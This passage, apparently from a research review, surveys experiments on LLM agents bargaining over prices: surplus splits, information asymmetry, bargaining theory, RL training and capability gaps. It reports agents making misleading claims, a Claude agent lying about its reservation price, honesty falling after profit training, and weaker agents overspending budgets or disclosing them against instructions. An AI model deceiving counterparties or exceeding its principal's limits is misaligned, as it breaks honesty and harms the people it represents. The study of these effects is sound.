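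These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. On average, a buyer whose real patience was 0.9 earned about $75 more with the best setting than with the honest one, on contracts that could create about $1,560 in total. A bigger obstacle to using the trick in a real sale is that both agents' instructions in the experiment stated the false number as a fact. A real dealer's agent would have no reason to believe a buyer's agent that claimed to be in no hurry, especially if every buyer's agent made the same claim. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when both sides misstate their patience.

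### When one side knows more

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) left patience out of the experiment and varied what each side knew. Their agents haggled over ten cheap household goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each round, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they hadn't traded within six rounds, both got nothing.

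The researchers ran five models against themselves, 80 times in each of four conditions. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit still knew the range it came from. For the rice, a seller's limit could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10 and a buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00. These were the average buyer shares in the deals that closed:

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Neither knows the other's |
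|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 71% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 71% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 67% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

When both sides had full information, including each other's limits, all five models split the surplus almost equally, with the buyer getting slightly more in most cases. This is the best evidence so far for the original claim, though few real buyers and sellers know each other's limits.

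In the two middle columns, the less-informed side got more than half of the surplus with every model, whether it was the buyer or the seller. This is surprising because theory predicts that the better-informed side gets most of the surplus. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer will pay up to $2.60 should be able to ask for $2.55 and refuse to move.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.60. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.60, so it starts there. The buyer doesn't know the seller's limit and starts at $1.20, the lowest that limit could be. If both concede at the same pace, they meet at $1.90 and the buyer gets 70% of the surplus. If the seller had also been guessing, it might have started at $3.00,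 and they would have met at $2.10, an equal split.

In this example, knowledge hurts the seller only because the seller opens with a realistic price and then concedes as fast as a buyer who opened with an unrealistic one. A seller that used its knowledge well would open higher or stop conceding. The researchers inferred this mechanism from the prices and didn't test it by changing the opening offers. If they are right, the advantage of knowing less could disappear once agents concede less readily.

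The better-informed agents tried to exploit their position by misleading the other side. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (helping the other side against the agent's own interest), with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading anyone. When only one side was fully informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, so misleading claims were typical. On a similar scale for trust, the less-informed agents were rated slightly more trusting than the neutral score of 2.

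Yet the misleading claims didn't get the informed side a larger share on average. At one point the paper attributes the uneven prices to dishonest agents exploiting trusting ones, but anchoring fits the results better, because exploitation would have moved prices in the opposite direction.

Agents that lied sometimes got good deals. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent selling a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30, though its real limit was $1.32. It sold the bread for $2.30, which gave it about three quarters of the surplus. In another, a GPT-5.2 agent selling bananas revealed its true limit of $1.20 and still sold them for $1.55, which gave it 44% of the surplus.

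### Two reasons to distrust a 50% result

The rule for setting the price may itself make even splits more likely. Suppose the seller asks for $2.00 in the same round as the buyer bids $2.40. They trade at $2.20, and each gets half of the 40-cent overlap. If they had taken turns, whoever answered second would have accepted the other's offer and kept the whole 40 cents. The rule therefore reduces the loss from conceding too much, which is one way weak negotiators lose money. It makes no difference when the two prices meet exactly, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that a few trials with alternating offers gave qualitatively similar results. Still, an agent that reached 50% in this game might do worse against a dealer who can accept its offer.

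The other problem is that averaging a model's gains over both roles can't show whether it splits the surplus evenly. In every completed deal, the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 100%, so when the same model plays both sides and nearly every deal closes, the average has to be about 50%, however unequal the deals are. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also report this average, get about 50% for all five models, and call it the fair-split point. Qwen3-Max, which gave buyers 91% and sellers 9% in Liang and Xu's experiment, would also average 50%.

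A trader who buys as often as they sell might not mind a bias towards buyers, because they would lose money when selling but gain it back when buying. Most consumers buy from firms far more often than they sell to them, so a model that favours sellers would repeatedly cost them money.

### Why GPT-5.2 favours sellers in one experiment and buyers in the other

Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, with apparently opposite results. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 38% of the surplus, or 39% when both sides were equally patient. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the buyer got 54% when each side knew the other's limit.

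The two figures come from different information conditions. In Liang and Xu's game, the buyer knows the demand and the seller doesn't, so the closest match is the condition in which only the buyer knows both limits. GPT-5.2 buyers got 37% in that condition, almost the same as in the supply contract. So GPT-5.2 may not consistently favor sellers, and may just be bad at using an information advantage in either role.

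That explanation doesn't fit every model. Qwen3-Max buyers also knew more than the sellers in the supply game, and they took 91% of the surplus. Buyers using Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got only 35% in the other experiment despite knowing more than the sellers.

The two games also differ in other ways. Offers alternate in one and are simultaneous in the other. The shop's agent has to calculate expected sales to know what a contract is worth, while the rice buyer only has to compare two prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also gave each agent a short personality, such as that of a budget-conscious shopper. Neither experiment changed these features one at a time, so the match between 37% and 38% could be a coincidence. Either way, a model that is "seller-friendly" in one kind of negotiation may not be in another.

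### When the deal covers more than the price

Real contracts usually include terms such as a delivery date or a warranty, and agents have more trouble with these. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Unless the paper says otherwise, each of the five models tested plays both the buyers and the sellers. The agents negotiate the price together with terms such as lease length or the right to return a product, and neither side knows how much the other values each term.

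To create more value, the agents have to find terms that are worth more to one side than they cost the other, like the warranty in the car example. They were rarely good at this. At most 8% of the negotiations ran out of time, but the signed contracts captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint value, depending on the model. Liang and Xu's agents captured 95%, but they had both sides' profit formulas and only one term to settle besides the payment.

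Liu and colleagues also counted how many contracts were both efficient and fair. A contract passed if its joint value was close to the highest possible and the product of the two sides' shares of that maximum was at least 0.20. For a fully efficient contract, this allows any split from about 28–72 to 72–28, which is a generous definition of fair. Even so, no more than 8.9% of any model's agreements passed.

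Most of the other 91% of contracts failed because they were inefficient, so they weren't necessarily unfair. The efficient contracts are better evidence of how the agents divide value. About 21% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements were efficient, meaning close to the highest possible value, but only 8.5% of all its agreements were both efficient and fair by the 0.20 rule. So about three in five of its efficient contracts were lopsided. For GPT-5.4, the share was a little under half. These proportions are based on few cases, since 21% of Claude's agreements is only about thirty contracts.

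The model's negotiating also doesn't fully explain the lopsided contracts. Only 40 of the 160 tasks had a single buyer facing a single seller. The others involved several buyers or sellers, and a party with rivals may get a small share however well its agent negotiates. This unevenness doesn't appear in the average scores, since every model's average score as a buyer was within eight points, out of a maximum of 100, of its average score as a seller.

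## Does repeated play or training lead agents to a fair split?

In the self-play experiments above, the agents started each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones. Agents in a real market could adapt to one another, either because they remember past deals or because their makers train them on the results. A lopsided split might then be temporary, because the side that keeps getting less could learn to ask for more. Economists have modelled this kind of adaptation since the 1990s, and in some models it leads to an equal split. It has not done so in experiments that train language models to maximise their own profit.

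### Why any division can last

The usual starting point is the Nash demand game. A buyer and a dealer each state, at the same time, how much of the surplus they want. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose dealers always demand $3,000 of the $4,000 surplus on the used car. A buyer then does best by demanding $1,000, because a buyer who demands more gets nothing and one who demands less gives up money. Likewise, if buyers always demand $1,000, a dealer does best by demanding $3,000. Neither side can gain by changing its demand alone, so this split is an equilibrium. So is every other split that adds up to exactly $4,000, even one that leaves the buyer with $1. Agents that learn from experience could get stuck at any of them.

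### When mistakes favour an equal split

In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young asked which of these divisions would last longest if people sometimes made mistakes. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) restates and extends Young's model. In the model, a random buyer and a random dealer play the demand game each period. Each looks at a random sample of recent games and makes the demand that would have earned the most against the other side's demands in that sample. If each side samples less than half of the recent record and nobody makes mistakes, the market eventually settles on one exact division, determined by chance, and stays there.

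Occasional mistakes can overturn a custom, and some customs are easier to overturn than others. Let x be the dealers' customary share of the surplus and s the smallest amount by which anyone changes a demand. Suppose a fraction p of the buyers in a dealer's sample asked for s more than their customary share. A dealer who keeps demanding x fails to trade with those buyers, so earns x × (1 − p) on average. A dealer who demands x − s earns that amount every time, which is more once p exceeds s/x. By the same reasoning, buyers lower their demands once the fraction of dealers in their samples who asked for s too much exceeds s/(1 − x).

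If prices move in steps of $100 and the customary price is $21,000, dealers get $3,000 from each deal and buyers get $1,000. Dealers give way once about 3.3% of buyers demand a lower price, while buyers hold out until 10% of dealers demand a higher one. Dealers are easier to move because they lose more when a deal fails. At $20,000 the threshold is 5% for both sides, so it takes more mistakes to dislodge this equal split than the $21,000 price. If mistakes are rare, the market spends nearly all its time at the custom that is hardest to dislodge.

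This argument assumes that both sides sample the same number of past games. Suppose dealers look at 90 games and buyers at 30. Two overreaching dealers are enough to move a buyer away from the equal split, because two is more than 5% of 30. At $21,000, it takes three mistakes to move either side. The custom that lasts longest therefore gives the dealers 75% of the surplus, which is also their share of the information (90 out of 120). More generally, the longest-lasting custom is close to Nash's solution with each side's sample size as its bargaining power. It is an equal split if both sides sample the same number of games and are equally averse to risk.

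This is probably the best theoretical argument that adaptation could make deals fair, because an agent with access to many past negotiations could give a household as large a sample as the dealer has. But the agent would need records of what dealers asked for, including in failed negotiations, and dealers have little reason to share them.

Agastya also considers a rule that lets one side take some of what is left over when the two demands add up to less than the whole surplus. This makes that side quicker to lower its demands, since it expects to recover part of what it gives up. If dealers can take half of any leftovers and buyers none, the longest-lasting custom gives dealers only a third of the surplus. An agent that is good at winning the last few dollars in each deal could thus leave its side worse off in the long run.

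### How a meaningless label can create a lasting gap

The long run can be very long. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a similar process to see what happens before it gets there. Their agents can demand only 30, 50 or 70 percent of the surplus. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other demands 70 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 30 |
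|---|---|---|---|
| **Demands 70** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **Demands 50** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| **Demands 30** | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against them, but with a small probability it chooses at random. When all agents look the same, the only stable custom is for everyone to demand 50. But the population can spend a very long time in what the researchers call a fractious state, where agents demand either 70 or 30 and often clash. In one run, the average agent got only about a quarter of the surplus, half of what an equal split would have given it.

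The researchers then gave half of the agents a "dark" tag and half a "light" one. The tags have nothing to do with ability, but agents can see them and remember how opponents with each tag behaved. Suppose that, by chance, a light agent has met several dark agents who demanded 70. Demanding 30 always succeeds, while demanding 50 fails whenever the opponent demands 70. Once more than 40% of the dark opponents it remembers demanded 70, the light agent does better by demanding 30 than 50. With a memory of 20 games, nine such opponents are enough.

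Dark agents then find that light ones often ask for only 30. Against opponents who demand either 30 or 50, asking for 70 yields the most on average once more than five in seven ask for 30. Each group's behaviour now confirms what the other expects. In one run with 100 agents, this pattern took 225 periods to develop. Agents with the same tag mostly split equally, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent usually got 70 and the light one got 30. All the agents followed the same rule, and the groups differed only in their history.

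An equal split is still the most likely outcome in the long run. But moving from the fractious state to an equal split took more than 100,000 periods on average with just 10 untagged agents, a memory of 13 games and a 10% chance of a random choice. With a memory of 18 games, it took about a million. The gap between tagged groups lasted even longer, and it closed so rarely that the researchers didn't try to measure how long that took.

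Axtell and colleagues note that no human society could have a million interactions per person. A software agent that bargained once a second would reach a million in under two weeks. But the time needed to reach a fair split grows exponentially with the length of the agents' memory and the size of the population, so a market of thousands of agents with long memories could stay unequal however fast they bargained. For AI agents, the tag might be the company that made the model, or whether the agent represents a consumer or a business.

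*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) reworks the simulation with a more elaborate model of how agents think. There, existing biases grow stronger and last, but classes don't emerge without them. The second finding is less reassuring for agents that learn from records of human deals, which may already contain such biases.

Whether LLM agents form bargaining customs in this way is still unclear. In the closest experiment, agents played a naming game, in which two randomly paired agents earn a reward if they choose the same word. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the experimenters, reports that groups came to favour particular words even when individual agents had no initial preference, and that small committed minorities could overturn an established choice. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data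 leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models may just be reproducing what they learned in training. In either case, the agents had no reason to care which word the group chose, whereas a buyer and a seller want different prices.

### Training agents on their own profits

Reinforcement learning is a more direct way for agents to adapt. A model negotiates many times, a program scores each result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that untrained agents split the surplus almost equally when both sides knew everything. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in the same haggling game. Its score was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The model attempted each negotiation 16 times, and training favoured the highest-ranked attempts.

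They trained the model as a buyer against a fixed, untrained seller, then as a seller against a fixed buyer, and finally in both roles against itself. They ran each setup with two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit the size of each update. The table shows how far the average price moved compared with untrained agents, as a percentage of the surplus. A positive number means the price moved in the seller's favour.

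| Training | Who knows both limits | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | Buyer | −45 | −46 |
| Seller only | Seller | +35 | +47 |
| Both roles | Buyer and seller | +7 | +6 |
| Both roles | Buyer | +19 | +22 |
| Both roles | Seller | +1 | −4 |
| Both roles | Neither | +15 | +23 |

On the used car, a shift of 45% of the surplus is worth $1,800. When only the seller was trained, using CISPO, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer was losing money. This game sets the price halfway between the two offers, so the buyer must have been bidding more than its own limit. The seller had therefore learned, in part, to exploit a weak model's mistakes, which might not work against a better one. The seller also lost many deals by asking too much. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and by 28 with CISPO.

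Honesty ratings also fell after training, although the training score did not depend on honesty. On the 0-to-4 scale, GPT-5.2 rated trained buyers about 0.35 points lower than untrained ones, and trained sellers 0.44 points lower with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. Some of this drop may reflect tougher offers more than less truthful statements. In one negotiation over salt, the untrained seller asked for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00, but both sent nearly the same bland message about wanting a fair price. The untrained seller was rated 2 for honesty and the trained one 0.

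Joint training most directly tests whether two agents that learn together reach a fair price, and here they didn't. When neither side knew the other's limit, the price moved towards the seller by 15% to 23% of the surplus, or roughly $600 to $900 on the car, probably because the model had learned more about selling than about buying. In the CISPO version, the jointly trained buyer lowered the price by 9% of the surplus against an untrained seller, while the jointly trained seller raised it by 27% against an untrained buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't explain why selling was easier to learn.

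The jointly trained agents also closed fewer deals. Both had learned to ask for more, and they had only a few rounds to agree. Each agent's score counted only its own share, so it could lose some deals and still come out ahead if it gained enough from the rest. When only the buyer knew both limits, CISPO training raised the seller's average gain by 15% of the surplus and lowered the buyer's by 22%, counting failed deals as zero. Efficiency dropped from 90% to 83%.

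These results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so larger models that reason before each offer might find a better balance. Each negotiation was also a one-off, so the agents could not enforce an equal split by remembering opponents, punishing greedy ones or building a reputation.

### A different training experiment, with softer agents

Bergemann and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and got nearly the opposite effect. They first had the models imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. Then they used reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, with the trained model randomly assigned to be buyer or seller.

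Imitation made the models tougher bargainers. The 8B buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%. But the 14B seller closed only 49% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. The 8B buyer's share fell back to 20%, and the 14B seller closed 99% of deals but got 40% of the surplus in them, about the same as before any training.

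The researchers blame the scoring, which gave agents little reason to refuse a bad deal. An agent could earn up to 1 point for its share of the surplus and up to 1.5 for following the format and making consistent offers. Walking away and accepting a deal at a loss both earned zero points for surplus. In negotiations where no price could benefit both sides, the 8B seller accepted a losing deal 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation training and 4% again after reinforcement learning.

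That can't be the whole explanation, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues also gave no reward for walking away, and their agents became tougher. The starting points may matter more. The 14B seller was losing half its deals when reinforcement learning began, so the easiest way to raise its score was to close more deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents already closed most of their deals before training, so they could gain more by pushing for a better price. GPT-4.1 is also a much stronger opponent than an untrained Qwen3-8B.

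In both experiments, training an agent on its own profit did not reliably lead to an equal split. But Bergemann and colleagues did not test what happens when both sides learn. They kept the opponent fixed, partly because two agents that learn together can settle into useless habits.

Most other recent studies also train only one side. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a mid-sized model as a buyer, and it extracted more surplus than models over ten times its size. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu and Chen, 2026) similarly trained a seller facing several buyers, which learned to open high and look for the customers who would pay most. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses a similar design for contracts with seven to ten terms, but its seller gets a fixed penalty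 when there is no deal. If only one side of a market can afford this kind of training, that side's gains come largely from the other side's losses.

### Rewarding agents for what both sides gain

Researchers have also trained both sides in games where cooperation can create more value. In an early example, Liao, Tomlin and Klein had models divide a set of items under cooperative, competitive and mixed goals, and repeatedly retrained them on filtered transcripts of their own games (*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, 2024). Scores rose 14- to 17-fold, and the models did better with human partners too. But much of a gain that large may have come from the models learning to play the game at all.

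In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents that start out cooperative stay that way. In one of their games, two agents repeatedly divide hats, books and balls, which can be worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. If the agents together ask for more of an item than there is, each gets an amount in proportion to its request.

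Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. One agent values each hat at 10 and each book at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. If both ask for everything, they split the hats and books evenly and earn 55 each, whereas they would earn 100 each if they took only the items they value most. But whatever the other does, an agent can get more in that round by asking for everything. When the researchers trained each agent on its own score, every model became greedy. In this example, the greedy result is equal but wastes 45% of the possible value.

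Their remedy is a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much the training reinforces each move. Ordinary training looks at a move's advantage, meaning how much better than average things went for the agent after making it. The new method adds a second term:

weight = own advantage + β × (other's advantage) × (own recent advantages)

Here β sets the weight of the second term, and recent rounds count more than older ones. Training reinforces moves that help the other side when the agent has been doing well and discourages them when it has been doing badly. The agent learns to return favours and to stop cooperating with someone who takes advantage of it. Agents trained this way earned more together than those trained only on their own scores, and greedy opponents could not easily exploit them.

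The training requires both agents' scores, which a car dealer and a consumer's agent would be unlikely to share, although the finished agent can bargain without them. The training also relies on repeated play. A household may not return to a dealer for years, but one provider's agents, serving thousands of households, could bargain with the same dealer's agent every day, which would give both sides a reason to cooperate.

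When both agents are learning, one can also gain an advantage by influencing how the other learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), an LLM agent learned to do this. In some repeated games it steered its opponent towards results that benefited both, and in others towards results that mainly benefited itself. An agent that adapts to its opponent may therefore be easier to exploit than one that doesn't adapt.

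A simpler remedy is to train each agent on the sum of both sides' gains, which Piche and colleagues describe as a cooperative variant. This would discourage greed over the hats and books, but it would not make the price of a car fair, because the total gain is the same at any price both sides can accept. The agents would learn to close the deal but not how to divide the gain. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) moves further from self-interest by training a model against a frozen copy of itself to reconcile two conflicting points of view, with no reward if they fail to agree. But those negotiations are about values, not money.

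The score would favour a price that splits the gains equally only if it depended on the split, as Nash's product of the two gains does. But a dealer whose agent already gets $21,000 would lose $1,000 per car by training it to aim for $20,000.

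## What happens when one side has the more capable agent?

A car dealer and a household choose their agents separately, so one of them will often have the more capable model. A *capability gap* is a difference in general ability between the two sides' models. In most experiments with such a gap, the side with the more capable model gets the better price. But the size of the advantage varies a lot, and some very capable models bargain well in one role and badly in the other.

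### Anthropic's office market

The best evidence involving real people and real goods comes from Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system.

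Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Until the end, participants didn't know that there were two models or which of the four markets would decide who actually received what. The market that counted was one of the all-Opus ones. Because the weaker agents were assigned at random, differences in results between the models can't be explained by keener bargainers choosing the better one.

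Of the more than 500 items on offer, 161 sold in at least two of the markets, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each effect was 12% to 13% of the mean price. Some individual differences were much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Opus started at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku started at $40 and came down to $35.

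Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The two averages cover different goods, so the $5.55 difference is not the cost of having the weaker buyer. Comparing identical items gives a cost of $2.45.

The two item-by-item effects suggest that upgrading both agents from Haiku to Opus would barely change the price. The seller's upgrade would raise it by $2.68 and the buyer's would lower it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents if the effects simply add up, as Anthropic's estimate assumes. So prices in this market depended much more on the gap in capability between the agents than on their overall capability. This supports the part of the original claim that says equal agents cancel each other out, but it doesn't show that they split the surplus equally.

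Opus also closed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Anthropic points out that this complicates the price comparison, because completed deals aren't a random sample. If Opus was better at finding people who really wanted an item, part of its higher price came from search rather than haggling. The person it represents gains either way, but a dealer's agent facing a single buyer would benefit less from skill at finding buyers.

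Participants could also tell their agents how to bargain, but this made less difference than the model. Some wanted to seem nice to their colleagues, while one told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggression paid 56 cents more on average, which could also be chance. The agents did respond to instructions, and one haggled in the style of a heartbroken cowboy because its principal had asked for that. But the estimates are imprecise, so tough instructions might have been worth a dollar or two.

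### A loss that people didn't notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results from best to worst. Twenty-eight participants had a Haiku agent in one mixed market and an Opus agent in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

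This doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to distinguish the result from chance, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. They were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone may prefer a snowboard bought at a bad price to a chair bought at a good one. If the ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus's advantages in the two roles would have cancelled out in the average.

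Yet these participants could compare four results for the same belongings, while an ordinary car buyer sees one price and never learns what another agent would have paid. Anthropic could measure the loss only because it assigned the models at random and saw the same items sell several times.

Unnoticed losses weaken the claim that agents will make deals fair, because that claim partly depends on customers to correct bad results. Customers who don't realise that their agent overpays have no reason to switch to another one, so its provider is under less pressure to improve it. They also can't discourage bad offers by refusing them, as responders do in the ultimatum game. Customer satisfaction would be a poor test of fairness too, since an agent that overpaid by 12% on every purchase might still get good ratings.

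### An earlier test with houses, cars and electronics

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already measured the effect of a capability gap in simulated sales, using older models. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including vehicles, electronic devices and properties, and had GPT-4o estimate each product's wholesale cost to the seller. They gave the seller's agent both figures, and the buyer's agent the retail price and a budget. The buyer's agent made the first offer, and the two agents then haggled for up to 30 rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against one another and themselves, over 50 of the products, with five different budgets for each product.

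To estimate what a weak agent costs its principal, the researchers took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and paired it with three weaker ones:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
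| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The price changes in the last column are much larger as shares of the surplus. Suppose two equally good agents would agree on $20,000 for the used car. A 2.1% rise costs the buyer $420, about a tenth of the $4,000 surplus. A 6.9% fall costs the dealer $1,380, about a third of it, and a 14.1% fall would take the price below the dealer's $18,000 limit. The paper describes the seller in that last case as earning 14% less, which is the drop in revenue. Profit falls by a larger percentage because the seller's costs stay the same.

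These percentages come from only 39 cases, those where all seven pairings reached a deal. Expensive properties dominate them, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. They also exclude failed negotiations, so they don't measure any harm a weak agent did by losing a sale.

In the full tournament, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across the nine models when they bought from GPT-3.5, but by 14.9 points when they sold to it. This may be partly because both agents knew the retail price, and a seller that refused to go far below it left even a good buyer little to gain. If real sales work the same way, a dealer would benefit more from a better agent than a household would.

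Weak agents also broke their principals' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. GPT-3.5 broke its limits in about 6% of cases in each role, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 2% in both. No buyer's agent overspent when its budget was at least the retail price, so the risk of overspending fell on people who couldn't afford the full price.

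Agents bargained less for buyers with more money. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a buyer with less than the retail price can only buy at a discount. But some agents with a budget 20% above the retail price paid more than the retail price. In transcripts the researchers read, the seller asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it despite being told to avoid this, and the seller then raised its price. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

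### Why the more capable model doesn't always win

Project Deal compared two models from the same company. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu did the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, in the supply-contract game they used for self-play. These were the average buyer shares:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 38% | 52% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35% | 42% |

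The more capable model did better in both roles, but the benefit depended on the opponent. A buyer using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 lost less than three points against a GPT-5.2 seller, which would be about $110 on the used car, but lost ten points against a GPT-5-mini seller. The seller's model again mattered more than the buyer's, since a GPT-5.2 buyer got 14 points more when the seller used GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly because it held out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds against 2.03 for GPT-5-mini.

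Comparing models from different companies gives a less orderly picture. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, each company's top model in the study. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal. With the self-play results added, the buyer shares were:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 38% | 43% | 66% |
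| **Gemini 3 Pro buys** | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller, keeping an average of only 27% of the surplus against the other two companies' models. Liang and Xu consider Gemini the strongest of the three in mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer. But that average includes its negotiations with Qwen sellers, which every buyer beat. Against each seller, Qwen3-Max got the largest share of the three buyers, including 61% from Gemini. Qwen3-Max would therefore be a good choice for a household buying a car but a poor one for the dealer selling it. All three models captured at least 98% of the possible surplus in self-play, so the differences don't come from one model being unable to do the arithmetic.

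Patience affected the split more than the choice of model did. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers' average share was about 67% when they were much more patient than the seller and 26% when they were much less patient. Changing the models made a difference of at most 17 points. Liang and Xu calculate that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in buyer shares and capability for only 8%. But that calculation uses only the self-play results, so it can't show how much a capability gap matters.

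Bergemann and colleagues ran a larger tournament in which five models negotiated in every possible pairing, 15,000 times in all, over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. The seller always posted the first price, and neither side knew the other's limit. OpenAI's o3 got the largest average share both as a buyer (47%) and as a seller (77%). Buyers' shares ranged from 12%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 62%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. On the used car, those shares mean prices of about $21,540 and $19,530, so the choice of models alone could change the price by about $2,000.

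o3 succeeded as a seller by asking for about three times its minimum price, where the other models asked for about twice theirs, and then coming down fast enough to close 96% of its deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed what an accommodating buyer gets. It gave up about two thirds of its remaining gain with each new offer, ended up with 24% of the surplus on average, and still closed fewer deals than any other buyer. Many companies train their models to be helpful and agreeable, which may be a handicap in this job.

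Pressure from o3 could also push weaker agents into deals that lost money. When o3 was the buyer and no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while a second copy of o3 never did.

The tournament also shows that upgrading both agents might not help a buyer. The buyer got 48.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself, but 32.3% when o3 did. Bergemann and colleagues think that posting the first price favours the seller and that o3 exploits this advantage more fully. For the car buyer, upgrading both agents from DeepSeek-V3 to o3 would add about $650 to the price.

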